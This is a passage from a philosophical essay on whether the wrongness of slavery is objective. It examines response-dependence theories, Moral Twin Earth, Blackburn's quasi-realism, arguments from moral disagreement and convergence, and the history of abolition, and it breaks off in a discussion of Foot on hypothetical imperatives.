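The repaired formula is a real improvement on the simple one. Suppose a government proposed giving everyone the drug to solve the moral problem of slavery. The simple formula implies that this would end the wrong as surely as freeing the slaves would. The repaired formula implies that the drug would leave the wrong exactly as it was and ensure that nobody objected to it again, which is surely correct.

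But the drugged people can use the same repair. Their philosophers can tie the word "wrong" to the feelings they actually have, and then say that slavery is not wrong in their world or in ours, and that it would remain permissible even if some chemical in the water made people squeamish about it. "Actually" refers to the speaker's own world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's own place, so under the repaired formula both they and we speak truly. The formula gives no reason to favour our row of the table, the top one, over theirs.

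The American philosopher David Lewis saw this difficulty in his own theory, which he published in 1989. Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values as the things that we would be disposed to value if conditions were ideal. López de Sa explains the parts of the definition:

- To value something is to want to want it. López de Sa wanted cigarettes but also wanted to be rid of the desire for them, so he did not value smoking.
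- Conditions are ideal when a person has imagined the thing as fully as possible.
- "We" means the speaker and everyone who is disposed to value as the speaker does.

Lewis analysed value in general, and Smith (1989) notes that a theory of right and wrong would have to be derived from such an analysis. For slavery, the theory might start from the claim that anyone who fully imagined being owned would want to want slavery to end, even if she profited from it.

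Lewis worried that we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above everything else. It seems wrong to say that these would then have been values. Lewis did not think his theory quite implied that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but he said that it "comes too close for comfort". He considered tying the theory to our actual dispositions, but *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (Koons 2003) quotes his verdict that this seems more "to hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it. Lewis seems right, because someone who asks about the drug wants to know whether anything makes our feelings a better guide than the drugged people's, and the revised theory doesn't answer that.

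Vallentyne thinks the repair achieves more than its users realise. Suppose that treating a person as property is what actual people disapprove of from the common point of view. Then, under the repaired formula, an act in any possible world is wrong exactly when it treats a person as property, whatever people in that world feel about it. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness is this feature and that our feelings serve only to identify it, so a theory of this kind is a form of objectivism. For this argument, he openly assumes that two properties are the same if they belong to the same things in every possible case.

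Even if we grant the assumption, we can ask why this feature should be called "wrongness" when the drugged people use that word for a different one. The theory's only answer is that we happen to disapprove of it. The repair makes the wrongness of slavery independent of what any individual thinks and of what any community might come to feel. It also makes the condemnation universal, covering slaveholders in every world. But our feelings still set the standard, so the repair achieves strict objectivity only if we don't ask why they should.

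The theory does not guarantee universal acceptance either, even among actual people. Koons argues that how people would respond under ideal conditions depends on moral commitments they already have. Two people might imagine the painless killing of an animal equally vividly, and only the one who already believed in animal rights would condemn it. A planter's son and an abolitionist's daughter might differ over slavery in the same way. Koons uses the phrase "the myth of the innocent disposition" for the idea that ideal conditions would reveal neutral dispositions beneath our upbringing. The theory can't require people to have had the right moral upbringing, because it was supposed to explain what is right.

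Disagreement of this kind would be a serious problem for the theory. In Vallentyne's version of the formula, an act is wrong only if *every* one of the relevant people would disapprove of it, and permissible only if every one of them would approve. If a single well-informed planter still approved of slavery while everyone else disapproved, slavery would be neither wrong nor permissible. Vallentyne is willing to accept that verdict on a few disputed matters, such as some forms of affirmative action, but it would be a strange verdict on slavery. Hume could reply that the planter does feel humanity but lets custom and self-interest overpower it. That psychological claim may be true of most planters, but it would have to be true of all of them for slavery to count as wrong under the theory.

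Koons concludes that we should stop making moral truth depend on feelings. He accepts that people without benevolence would never have developed a morality. But once people care about each other, they can work out rules that protect people from cruelty, and whether a rule is correct need not depend on how anybody feels about it. He sets aside the version of sentimentalism on which an act is wrong if it *merits* disapproval, because that version does not have this problem. He says slavery always merited outrage, even when most people were incapable of feeling any. The drug would not change what slavery merits, but a sentimentalist who adopts this version has to explain what it means for an act to merit disapproval.

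### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. If we say "water is H2O" and Twin Earth's inhabitants say "water is not H2O", we are not disagreeing with them, because the word refers to one liquid here and another there. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a moral version of the story to challenge moral realists such as Richard Boyd, who thought that moral words get their meaning in much the same way as "water" does.

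*Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, sets out the case. Suppose that "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates our practices of praise and blame, and that for us this property is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, people otherwise very like us praise and blame according to Kantian principles, so their word "right" refers to a different property. If we say it is right to tell a lie that spares many people misery, and they say it isn't, both statements may be true. We would be talking past each other, as people do about the two liquids. But it seems obvious that we and the Kantians are giving different answers to the same moral question, and *Moral Twin Earth* takes this to suggest that moral words do not work the way "water" does.

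The drugged people correspond to the moral twins in Horgan and Timmons's argument, which Sean Holland extended to response-dependent theories in 2001 and which applies easily to the repaired formula. Imagine that an abolitionist from our world arrives in theirs, points to a man in chains and says "this is wrong". The owner says that it isn't. According to the formula, each has made a true statement about how people in their own world respond, so neither has contradicted the other. The repair keeps slavery wrong in the drugged world, but it does so by giving "wrong" a different meaning in each world, so that the abolitionist and the owner are misunderstanding each other rather than disagreeing about slavery.

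*Problems for moral twin earth arguments* maintains that Holland's extension depends on his targeting a direct response-dependent account. The repaired formula is direct because it defines wrongness itself by people's disapproval. A less direct theory might avoid his objection.

Defenders of naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties, usually reply in one of two ways, according to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Some try to undermine the intuition that the twins disagree. For example, Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defended these intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Other naturalists accept the intuition and try to develop an account of moral language that fits it.

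A problem remains even if we doubt our intuitions about what words mean on distant planets. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, describes an imaginary visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has moral knowledge in both communities' terms and has to decide which to consult. If the abolitionist learned the drugged people's language perfectly, she would know that holding the man is wrong in her sense and not wrong in theirs, but she would still have to decide whether to break his chains. The owner wants her to leave the chains alone, so the two disagree about what to do, whatever their words refer to.

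Expressivists think this is what moral disagreement fundamentally is. In the 1940s Charles Stevenson called it disagreement in attitude. Two people can disagree in this way without describing anything differently, as when one wants a window open and the other wants it shut. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) takes Horgan and Timmons's argument seriously but rejects it. The paper presents the argument as a defence of noncognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism.

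### Blackburn's quasi-realism

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn starts from expressivism and tries to show that an expressivist is entitled to say what realists say, a programme he calls quasi-realism. Realists say, for example, that slavery would be wrong whatever we felt about it. Other sentimentalists have looked for a definition of "wrong" that makes this sentence true. Blackburn thinks the sentence is itself a moral judgement, which expresses an attitude towards slavery in situations where people feel differently about it.

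People often have attitudes of this kind. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and keep him there however much he begged. His wish applied to a situation in which he would wish for the opposite. In the same way, a woman who opposes slavery can oppose it in the drugged world too, although she knows she would approve of it if she lived there.

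In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn describes a moral sensibility as something that takes in facts about a situation, which may include people's feelings, and yields an attitude. Someone who says it would be all right to wear shoes in the temple if the worshippers stopped minding has a sensibility that responds to the worshippers' feelings, as it should. Blackburn considers a person who says it would be right to kick dogs if we had different sentiments. This person wants his view of kicking dogs to depend on how people feel about it, when it ought to depend on what the kick does to the dog. Decent people do not want to judge that way, so they reject what he says.

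Disapproval of slavery likewise responds to facts such as the beatings and the sale of children, which the drug would not change. Blackburn can therefore reject step 1 of the argument about the drug. He thinks that "slavery is wrong" expresses disapproval, but not that it *reports* disapproval or that disapproval makes slavery wrong. If asked what does make it wrong, he will talk about what happens to the slaves.

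This gives the condemnation universal scope without assuming that values are part of the fabric of the world. The claim that every slaveholder acts wrongly expresses disapproval of slaveholding by anyone, anywhere, including Aristotle's neighbours and the drugged owners. A quasi-realist can also call the claim true, since on this view saying "it is true that slavery is wrong" adds nothing to "slavery is wrong" except perhaps emphasis.

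Quasi-realism also handles Moral Twin Earth better than the repaired formula does. The abolitionist and the owner disagree because she is against his keeping the man in chains and he is for it. Under the formula, she had to admit that what he said was true in his language. For a quasi-realist, calling the owner's judgement true would mean agreeing with it, so she doesn't have to call it true.

A drugged quasi-realist could also say that slavery is permissible whatever anyone feels. The table would still have two rows, with no neutral way to choose between them. Blackburn does not think this is a defect, because he thinks anyone who tries to work out which row is right is already making a moral judgement. This would not have satisfied Mackie, who wanted to know whether anything backs up our concern for slaves. A quasi-realist can reply only with more moral reasons.

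Whether quasi-realism secures strict objectivity depends on whether we are asking a moral question or a question about what the world contains. A quasi-realist can sincerely say, as a moral claim, that slavery is wrong for some reason other than anyone's disapproval of it. But he cannot point to a moral fact in the world that explains our disapproval. He also does not claim that everyone would come to agree that slavery is wrong, since a drugged slave owner might be perfectly consistent and never change his mind.

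The programme also depends on solving the Frege–Geach problem, a difficult problem in the philosophy of language. A person can say "if slavery is wrong, so is catching runaway slaves" without disapproving of slavery, so "wrong" does not express disapproval in that sentence. Blackburn has suggested that such a sentence expresses a view about which attitudes go together, in this case that nobody should condemn slavery and tolerate slave-catching. Philosophers still dispute whether any suggestion of this kind can cover everything people say with moral words.

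### Whether one can be fundamentally wrong

A quasi-realist can easily say that other people are mistaken about morality, because that only requires disagreeing with them. It is harder to explain what someone is doing when she says "I think eating meat is all right, but I might be wrong", since she isn't both approving and disapproving. On Blackburn's account, she suspects that she would change her opinion if she improved her outlook, such as by gaining information, imagination or sympathy. She may think, for example, that a day in a slaughterhouse would change her mind and make her a better judge of the matter.

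Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, a paper of 2007, accepts that this accounts for many of our worries about moral error. He argues that it fails when the error is fundamental, meaning that no change the person would regard as an improvement would lead her to correct it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. My moral judgement is mistaken only if some change that I would regard as an improvement would lead me to give it up.
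2. A judgement of mine is fundamentally mistaken if it is mistaken and no such change would lead me to give it up.
3. So no judgement of mine can be fundamentally mistaken.

This does not protect anyone else. The woman can think that a drugged owner is fundamentally mistaken, because his approval of slavery would survive every change he would call an improvement, but not every change she would call one. She might then wonder whether she is fundamentally mistaken about something else, perhaps the way she treats animals. If Egan is right, a quasi-realist has to tell her that she can't be, though other people can, and everyone would have to claim the same exemption for themselves.

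The formula that defines wrongness as whatever people as they actually are would disapprove of from the common point of view has a similar problem, with "we" in place of "I". It implies that people cannot all be wrong once they have reached that point of view. Suppose a virus infected our ancestors long ago and left human beings unable to mind some terrible thing. We would not disapprove of it even from the common point of view, so the formula would imply that it is not wrong.

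Blackburn replied in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009) that Egan had taken him to be defining moral error, when he was only explaining what people are doing when they judge that somebody is in error. A quasi-realist therefore need not accept step 1. Blackburn thinks that a person who accepted it would be showing extraordinary confidence, which a modest person lacks, because she would be ruling out in advance that she had started too far from the truth to reach it. As he did with the drug, he takes a claim that seemed to follow from his theory and treats it as an attitude that sensible people reject.

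Sebastian Köhler argues in *What is the Problem with Fundamental Moral Error?* (2015) that the objection still holds. Even if Blackburn is explaining only judgements about error, he must explain the judgement "I might be fundamentally mistaken". If a person doubts a judgement by suspecting that some improvement would change her mind, then to think it fundamentally mistaken she would have to both suspect that an improvement would change her mind and rule that out. Blackburn is surely right that a modest person would not claim to be immune from fundamental error, but he needs to explain what her modesty consists in, and his original account of doubt does not.

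An expressivist could try to explain it by the difference between admiring an ideal and recognising someone who meets it. Many planters admired humaneness in general but thought that abolitionists were fanatics. The woman might likewise suspect that somebody more humane than she is would condemn the way she treats animals, and that she would dismiss this person as a crank if they met. No change that she could recognise as an improvement would settle this doubt. This explanation captures much of the worry, but it doesn't help if her whole idea of what it is to be humane is mistaken, because then the judge she admires will be mistaken too.

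One could also accept Egan's conclusion but deny that it is a serious problem. The woman can still doubt any of her opinions, including her opinion of slavery. Nobody has gone through every improvement she would welcome, so nobody knows which of her opinions would survive them all. She only has to give up the thought that she might be wrong in a way that nothing she would count as an improvement could reveal. A realist can keep that thought, though it is hard to see how he could correct such an error.

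## Whether people came to agree about slavery because it is wrong

Before 1700, virtually every culture supported slavery, as Smyth (2019) observes in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*. Today no country's law allows one person to own another, and although traffickers still hold people by force, hardly anyone defends slavery in public. A realist may see this change as a discovery, like finding out that the earth goes round the sun. Perhaps so many different societies reached the same answer because it is right. But people also come to agree because they copy each other, or because somebody forces them to. Their agreement is evidence that slavery is wrong only if they reached it in some other way.

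### Mackie on ways of life

Mackie took the differences in moral codes between societies, periods and classes as evidence against objective values. Scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they draw conclusions from inadequate evidence, whereas moral opinions tend to follow the way people live. People approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and it would be odd to suppose that they adopted it after noticing its value. In the same way, an Athenian whose household ran on slave labour would probably approve of slavery. His way of life explains his opinion well enough, and adding that he perceived an objective value poorly explains nothing more.

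People who turn against the way of life they grew up in pose a problem for this argument. According to *Other Mackie Articles* (2012), a blog post that summarises his views, Mackie replied that reformers make an existing moral code more consistent. Abolitionists, for example, pointed out that slavery did not fit the ideal that all people are born free and equal. This describes much of what abolitionists said, but people can also remove the inconsistency by giving up the ideal instead of slavery. In the 1840s and 1850s the president of a Virginia college taught his students that slavery was justified and that the doctrine of equality was false.

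Realists usually reply to Mackie that people are self-interested, biased and badly informed, so we should expect them to disagree even about objective facts. Smyth accepts that this is a good answer to the claim that there are no moral facts, but he thinks disagreement is a more serious problem for moral knowledge. If the woman who condemns ancient slavery says that interest and upbringing distort moral beliefs in general, she has given a reason to distrust her own. Unless she can explain both why the Greeks got slavery wrong and why she is better placed to get it right, she can be right only by luck.

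Many realists say that the Greeks were mistaken about non-moral facts. Smyth quotes the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, who thinks Aristotle defended slavery because he falsely believed that foreigners were too unintelligent to look after themselves. Smyth doubts that such beliefs usually explain people's moral views. Someone disgusted by cockroaches may say we should exterminate them because they spread disease, but he would probably want to even if they didn't. Some beliefs that look factual are also really moral ones. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. He was addressing Jews, so he can hardly have thought they couldn't follow an argument.

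Smyth also calculates that if three quarters of moral beliefs rest on gut feeling, and two people's beliefs are independent of each other, factual beliefs lie behind both sides of only about 6% of disagreements (0.25 × 0.25). He assumes the three quarters, and people who argue with each other have usually influenced each other, so the figure is unreliable. But his general point fits Aristotle, who went on believing in natural slaves while crediting the Egyptians with inventing mathematics.

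### Wiggins on having nothing else to think

The Oxford philosopher David Wiggins, a follower of Hume, agreed with Mackie that values come from human beings, but denied that this makes moral truth impossible. People invented the metre, but they do not decide how many metres high a door is. Wiggins thought that people likewise developed the scale on which they measure cruelty and justice, but do not decide where slavery falls on it.

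Wiggins tied the truth of a belief to the explanation of why people agree on it. Suppose that every pupil in a class writes that 17 × 23 = 391. If each of them did the multiplication, the best explanation of their agreement is that anyone who multiplies correctly has nothing else to think. If they all copied from one girl, their agreement is evidence only of what she wrote. Wiggins believed that some moral agreement is like the agreement of pupils who did the multiplication. In his view, people came to think slavery unjust because, once they had considered what it was and what anyone could say in its favour, there was "nothing else to think". He called this a vindicatory explanation, because it shows that people are right to hold the belief it explains.

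For slavery, an explanation of this kind would need four parts:

1. It would set out the considerations, including what slavery did to slaves and what its defenders said for it.
2. It would show that these considerations rule out any other verdict. The defence that slaves are naturally inferior would have to fail, and so would the defence that they are well treated.
3. It would show that these considerations changed people's minds, and that fashion or force did not do all the work.
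4. It would explain why so many intelligent people failed to reach the same verdict for so long, which is the part Smyth's problem calls for.

A historian who offers the second part has to judge the arguments about slavery as well as record who made them. A historian can fairly do this, just as a teacher has to be able to multiply to explain that her pupils wrote 391 because it is the right answer, and nobody thinks that this makes arithmetic a matter of opinion. The difference is that everyone who multiplies accepts the result, whereas plenty of people who thought about slavery defended it. Wiggins answers that they could defend it only by abandoning the point of view that people share when they reason about how to treat each other. If he is right, there is nothing else to think for anyone who takes up that point of view, but Hume's malicious being never takes it up. The explanation would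 therefore support the truth of the judgement without making it objective in the strict sense.

### The cannibals of Brazil

Wiggins relied on human beings having enough in common to share a point of view, and Mackie's evidence suggests that they may not. In his *Ethics* (2006), Wiggins replies by citing a sixteenth-century essay by Michel de Montaigne about the Tupinambá of Brazil. The Tupinambá treated their prisoners of war well for a long time, then killed them with swords, roasted them and sent pieces to absent friends, all for revenge rather than food. Montaigne thought this barbarous, but less so than what his fellow Frenchmen were doing to one another in their wars of religion, since it is worse to torture and burn a living man than to eat a dead one.

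Wiggins takes two lessons from the essay. The first is that we should find out what two peoples' acts mean to them before deciding that they disagree. Frenchmen understood revenge, and they would also have recognised the courage and marital love that the Tupinambá admired. The second is that, although no list of verdicts has everyone's assent, there may be verdicts that people could come to share through reasonable persuasion. Wiggins calls this hope the objectivist's faith and declines to predict that it will come true.

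There are grounds for doubting even this modest claim. Montaigne knew the Tupinambá mostly from what he had read and heard. Recognising another people's courage is also much easier than agreeing with them about whom they may kill. And if Wiggins is relying on an internal standard of truth, a thorough egoist's judgement may be true for the egoist and false for everyone else. Wiggins can avoid this only if human nature makes people's values similar enough, and Mackie's evidence puts that in question.

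One detail of the story is especially awkward for anyone who trusts moral agreement, because it shows two very different peoples coming to agree, partly through observation and inference, on a practice worse than the one it replaced. The Tupinambá saw the Portuguese kill prisoners by burying them to the waist, shooting arrows into them and then hanging them. They reasoned that people so skilled in every kind of wickedness must have found a harsher revenge than their own, and began to copy it.

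### Wright's tests

The British philosopher Crispin Wright thinks that we can grant moral claims truth and still ask how objective they are. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, argues that truth is fairly easy to come by. If people make assertions on a subject, deny them, draw inferences from them and hold each other to standards, then some of those assertions can be true. What their truth consists in may vary from subject to subject. It makes little sense to suppose that a joke is extremely funny although no human being could ever find it so. In such a subject, truth may be no more than lasting justification, which Wright calls superassertibility:

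*S* is superassertible if and only if some state of information justifies *S*, and *S* remains justified however anyone enlarges or improves that information.

"Slavery is wrong" is true in this sense if good moral thinking supports it and no further fact or reflection would ever overturn it. A realist goes further and holds that moral beliefs represent facts, somewhat as a photograph represents a scene. Wright proposes two tests of whether they do.

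If two cameras take incompatible pictures of the same scene, Wright argues, something must be wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. So if moral beliefs represent facts, then whenever two people disagree, except about vague cases, at least one of them must have a cognitive fault such as ignorance, prejudice or bad reasoning. Wright doubts that morality passes this test, because people seem able to disagree about the moral status of animals or about mercy-killing without any such fault.

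Slavery looks more promising for the realist because its defenders had many faults, but the realist has to show that anyone who defended it must have had one. Gibbard's coherent Caligula approves of torture without any obvious fault of this kind. A realist could insist that failing to see that torture is wrong is itself a cognitive fault, but a fan of *The Simpsons* could say the same of anyone who doesn't find it funny.

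Wright's other test is whether the facts explain anything besides people's beliefs about them. The ice on a pond explains why somebody believes the pond has frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a man slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. Wright cannot think of anything that a moral obligation explains unless somebody first recognizes the obligation.

A realist might say that injustice caused slave revolts, but the rebels acted because they hated what their masters did to them, so the explanation still depends on somebody's attitudes. Or the realist might point to the early deaths of slaves on sugar plantations, which overwork caused whether or not anybody disapproved. This example meets the test if the injustice of slavery simply consists in things like overwork. Wright sets such views aside and wonders why a realist would want one when the claim that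 slavery is wrong can be true without it.

Failing these tests would not require anyone to tolerate slavery. Wright points out that someone who makes no cognitive mistake may still have a moral shortcoming, although only a person who already takes a moral point of view can recognise it.

### Huemer's long trend

In 2016 the American philosopher Michael Huemer reversed Mackie's argument, reasoning that if disagreement counts against moral facts, growing agreement must count in their favour. He saw a trend over many centuries towards the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion, which he called liberal values. Murder and war have become less common. Most states gave up judicial torture, and over two centuries every state outlawed slavery. Women gained the vote, and colonies gained independence. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational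 Convergence*, Hassan quotes Huemer's explanation: "Why was slavery abolished? Because slavery was unjust."

Huemer thinks that people can grasp moral truths by intuition, much as they grasp mathematical truths, but that bias and custom interfere. In his view, a few reformers overcome the bias and others gradually follow. He argues that his opponents must believe in a remarkable coincidence, since slavery, torture, war and the exclusion of women all lost support during roughly the same period.

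*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) answers that these changes did not happen independently, so there is little coincidence to explain. Campaigners against slavery and for women's rights borrowed each other's language. The American Revolution gave the French an example, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations in 1948, just after a war that had affected most of them. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a blog post in the form of a dialogue, makes the same point with neckties. Important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria now wear them, but nobody concludes that wearing a tie is objectively correct.

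Hassan describes other ways people come to agree without good reasons. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room judged how far a spot of light was moving. Their estimates differed widely at first but converged when they had to announce them to a group. Political pressure can also produce agreement. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states paid a special tax. This gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, which their descendants may have come to hold sincerely.

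Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines Huemer's argument. This is too quick, because listing other possible explanations does not refute the one Huemer gives. But Hassan is right that Huemer has to show from history that people changed their minds for good reasons. Bernard Williams, whom Hassan quotes, thought that people might well come to agree in ethics, but he denied that the way things are would have guided them to agreement, as it can in science.

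Some of the causes Hopster lists are compatible with Wiggins's explanation. Imitation and pressure can spread any opinion, good or bad. But Hopster also says that people learned from history which norms lead to suffering, and that opinion changed as groups who had been excluded from the discussion joined it. A person who changes her mind about slavery after hearing from a former slave has acquired a reason for her new view. Hopster fairly counts such causes against Huemer, because they don't require moral facts independent of all minds, but they are the sort of causes Wiggins needs.

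Huemer also asks how people could reason from "we should respect members of our own tribe" to "we should respect outsiders". They need the premise that the two groups do not differ in any relevant way, and he thinks only intuition can supply it. Hopster replies that people dislike inconsistency. Somebody who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat will feel some pressure to find a difference or change his mind. Hopster admits that this pressure does not determine how people resolve the inconsistency, as the Virginia college president illustrates. So Huemer is right that consistency leaves something unexplained, but sympathy of the kind Hume described could explain it as well as an intuition of independent facts could.

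### How abolition happened

For most of history, people who objected to slavery objected to the enslavement of particular groups. The historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was no movement against slavery as such before the eighteenth century. In the mid-sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the native people it had conquered in the Americas, and the Crown put some limits on the practice. Roman and medieval lawyers had long taught that slavery was contrary to natural law but accepted it as a custom of nations.

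Some early steps against the slave trade had little to do with concern for slaves. After the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, leading colonists from Massachusetts to Virginia tried to restrict the import of Africans. Antislavery opinion played some part, but they mainly wanted to control who came to their colonies. Most colonies also no longer needed imported slaves, because the enslaved population was growing without imports.

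In 1772 the English judge Lord Mansfield ordered the release of James Somerset, an enslaved man whose godparents had brought his case to court. The historian Orville Vernon Burton recounts that many people wrongly concluded that the ruling had abolished slavery in Britain, and that slavery continued to flourish in the West Indies. Quakers founded the first British abolitionist organisation in 1783, and a larger committee against the slave trade followed in 1787. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas, began the revolution that created Haiti.

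Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. William Wilberforce had led the campaign there for two decades. Yet that same year, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, he wrote that the slaves were not yet capable of enjoying freedom and that slavery should continue for a while. Parliament passed a law to free the slaves in most British colonies only in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, and Brazil in 1888.

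The arguments against slavery were old by the time people gave it up, which is strange if they gave it up because they came to see that it was wrong. Hopster draws on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argued in 2010 that moral argument was not enough to end slavery. Pleasants thinks people put up with slavery because they could not imagine doing without it, and that ignorance of how bad it was played little part. In his view, the old arguments could have an effect once market economies offered wage labour as a competitive alternative.

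Kwame Anthony Appiah has emphasised honour instead, arguing that people gave up practices such as duelling when they came to see them as shameful. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that people came to ridicule both duelling and Chinese footbinding, but finds it almost unthinkable that ridicule could have ended the slave trade.

Brown goes further than Pleasants. He thinks abolition was very unlikely, given eighteenth-century conditions. The slave trade was still profitable, and he knows of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that simply decided to stop. Ideals alone could not end it, because important people also had to see some benefit in ending it. He admits that nobody can prove what would have happened without the abolitionists. He also gives ideas more credit than he once did. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says that new ways of thinking in the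 eighteenth century deepened antislavery feelings that people already had.

A discovery can depend on chance. Alexander Fleming found penicillin because a mould happened to get into one of his dishes, and penicillin still kills bacteria. Likewise, slavery could be wrong even if abolition was a fluke. But if Brown is right, the history is bad evidence for Huemer, whose argument depends on moral truth steadily influencing people over the centuries. The history would also count against the view that industry would have ended slavery by itself.

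### What argument could not do

American abolitionists often appealed to very general principles. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that these appeals largely failed to move slavery's defenders. For example, slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule, but one quoted in the Adventist Review wrote that loving his neighbour could not require him to inflict "a ruinous injury" on that neighbour, and that immediate freedom would be such an injury. Asking a slaveholder to imagine himself as a slave worked no better, since he could reply that in that position he would need a master.

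The arguments against slavery occasionally persuaded its defenders. As a newspaper editor in 1835, William Henry Brisbane, who came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, attacked slavery's religious critics. According to Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery*, he tried to refute the Baptist educator Francis Wayland's case against slavery, found that he couldn't, and became an abolitionist. The Virginia college president also studied Wayland's case, but he taught his students how to answer it.

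Even people who opposed slavery on principle could still be biased. In the Prindle Institute podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes the French philosopher Condorcet, who held that both women and slaves were being denied their rights. He wanted women to have their rights immediately. But he feared that sudden emancipation would ruin the slaveholders and the economy, so he proposed a plan that would have made most slaves wait decades for their freedom.

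Anderson thinks that powerful people overcome such biases only when those below them object in ways they can't ignore. Southern writers argued at length that slaves were happier than northern wage workers. She points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to become slaves, as free people do in Hare's imaginary Juba. Slaves also walked off plantations without a pass, broke tools and ate their masters' pigs. In Anderson's view, moral principles are rules that people can jointly accept, so each of these acts was evidence that slavery was not such a rule.

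But resistance alone can't be enough. Hundreds of thousands of white Southerners fought a war to keep slavery, which showed just as plainly that they did not accept its abolition. Anderson has a reason to give their refusal less weight, because slaveholders profited from slavery and had the power to silence the people it harmed. It is also doubtful that reform always requires the victims to resist, since legislators have protected young children and animals, who did not campaign for themselves.

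In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes that we judge a moral change by how it came about. If people changed their norms through learning, particularly by correcting a bias or trying out another way of living, we have reason to think the new norms are better. This lets us assess a change without first assuming that it was an improvement. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) gives examples of trying out another way of living. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after emancipation, and freed people's disputes over its terms helped shape others' understanding of freedom.

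### What agreement is evidence of

People often agree on something false. Brown describes the Atlantic slave trade as the wealthy and powerful of Europe and West Africa conspiring to exploit the weak. They agreed well enough to trade for centuries, but the captives had no say. A belief can also be true when few people share it. If slavery was wrong, an Athenian slave who thought that nobody should own him was right, however few free men agreed with him.

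The woman who condemns ancient slavery was right to suspect that she holds her opinion because of when and where she was born. Almost everyone alive today learned as a child that slavery is wrong, so the number of people who believe it adds little to the evidence. But a pupil who copies from somebody who did the multiplication has the right answer for a good reason, even if he could not have worked it out himself. Similarly, the woman has a good reason for her opinion if it goes back to people like Brisbane, who tested the arguments, and to people who had escaped slavery and could describe it, but not if it goes back only to colonists who wanted to control immigration.

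History suggests that people came to agree about slavery both because of the arguments against it and because circumstances changed. Wiggins's explanation needs four parts. Historians can document the considerations against slavery very fully, and the defences of it look weak to anyone who examines them now. It is less clear how much those considerations changed people's minds, since Pleasants and Brown both think that arguments were not enough without changing circumstances. The long failure to condemn slavery is easier to explain, because the people who defended it usually profited from it, rarely had to listen to slaves, and could see no other way to get the work done. An explanation of this kind meets Smyth's demand, because it gives the woman a reason to trust her own judgement over a slaveholder's without first assuming that she is right.

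This is good evidence that people learned something about slavery, although they learned it late and with a great deal of luck. It isn't evidence that the wrongness of slavery is independent of all human feeling, because both a realist and Hume, who based morality on feeling, could accept the whole explanation.

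## Whether a wrong act gives every agent a reason to stop

Even if people learned that slavery is wrong, it does not follow that every slaveholder had a reason to give it up. Hume could not find a reason that would satisfy his sensible knave, and some slaveholders might be harder to persuade. Suppose a Virginia planter knows exactly what slavery does to the people he owns and understands the arguments against it. His values are consistent with each other, and abolition would serve none of them. He does not fear a revolt or God's judgement, he does not want anyone in Boston to admire him, and he cares about his slaves' pain only when it slows their work. The woman who condemns ancient slavery will say that he acts wrongly. She may also want to say that he has a normative reason to stop, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of stopping, even though he plainly has no motive to do so.

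Four claims about him all look plausible:

1. It is wrong for the planter to hold slaves.
2. If an act is wrong for someone, he has a reason not to do it.
3. A person has a reason to do something only if he could come to be moved to do it by thinking clearly about the facts and about what he already cares about.
4. No amount of such thinking would move the planter to give up his slaves.

They can't all be true. With *W* for "slaveholding is wrong for him", *R* for "he has a reason to stop" and *M* for "clear thinking could move him to stop", they run:

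*W*, *W* → *R*, *R* → *M*, not-*M*

The first two claims together imply that the planter has a reason to stop. The third then implies that clear thinking could move him, but according to the fourth, it couldn't. At least one of the claims must therefore be false, and philosophers have rejected each of them.

If slavery is wrong for every slaveholder, and a wrong act always gives the agent a reason against it, then every slaveholder has a reason to stop. Much depends on the second claim, which connects universal scope with universal authority.

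The third claim is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls existence internalism, the view that a consideration is a reason for someone only if some fact about that person's motivation holds. It differs from judgement internalism, the view that nobody genuinely judges that she has a reason unless she is motivated in some way. The puzzle about the planter would remain even if he had no opinion about his reasons.

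### Morality and etiquette

The British philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), denies that an act's wrongness always gives the agent a reason not to do it. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell someone how to get what he wants, from categorical ones, which apply to him whatever he wants. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, we withdraw the advice on learning that he isn't going home after all, but we don't withdraw "you should free your slaves" on learning that the planter would rather keep them. This difference seems to show that moral judgements are categorical.

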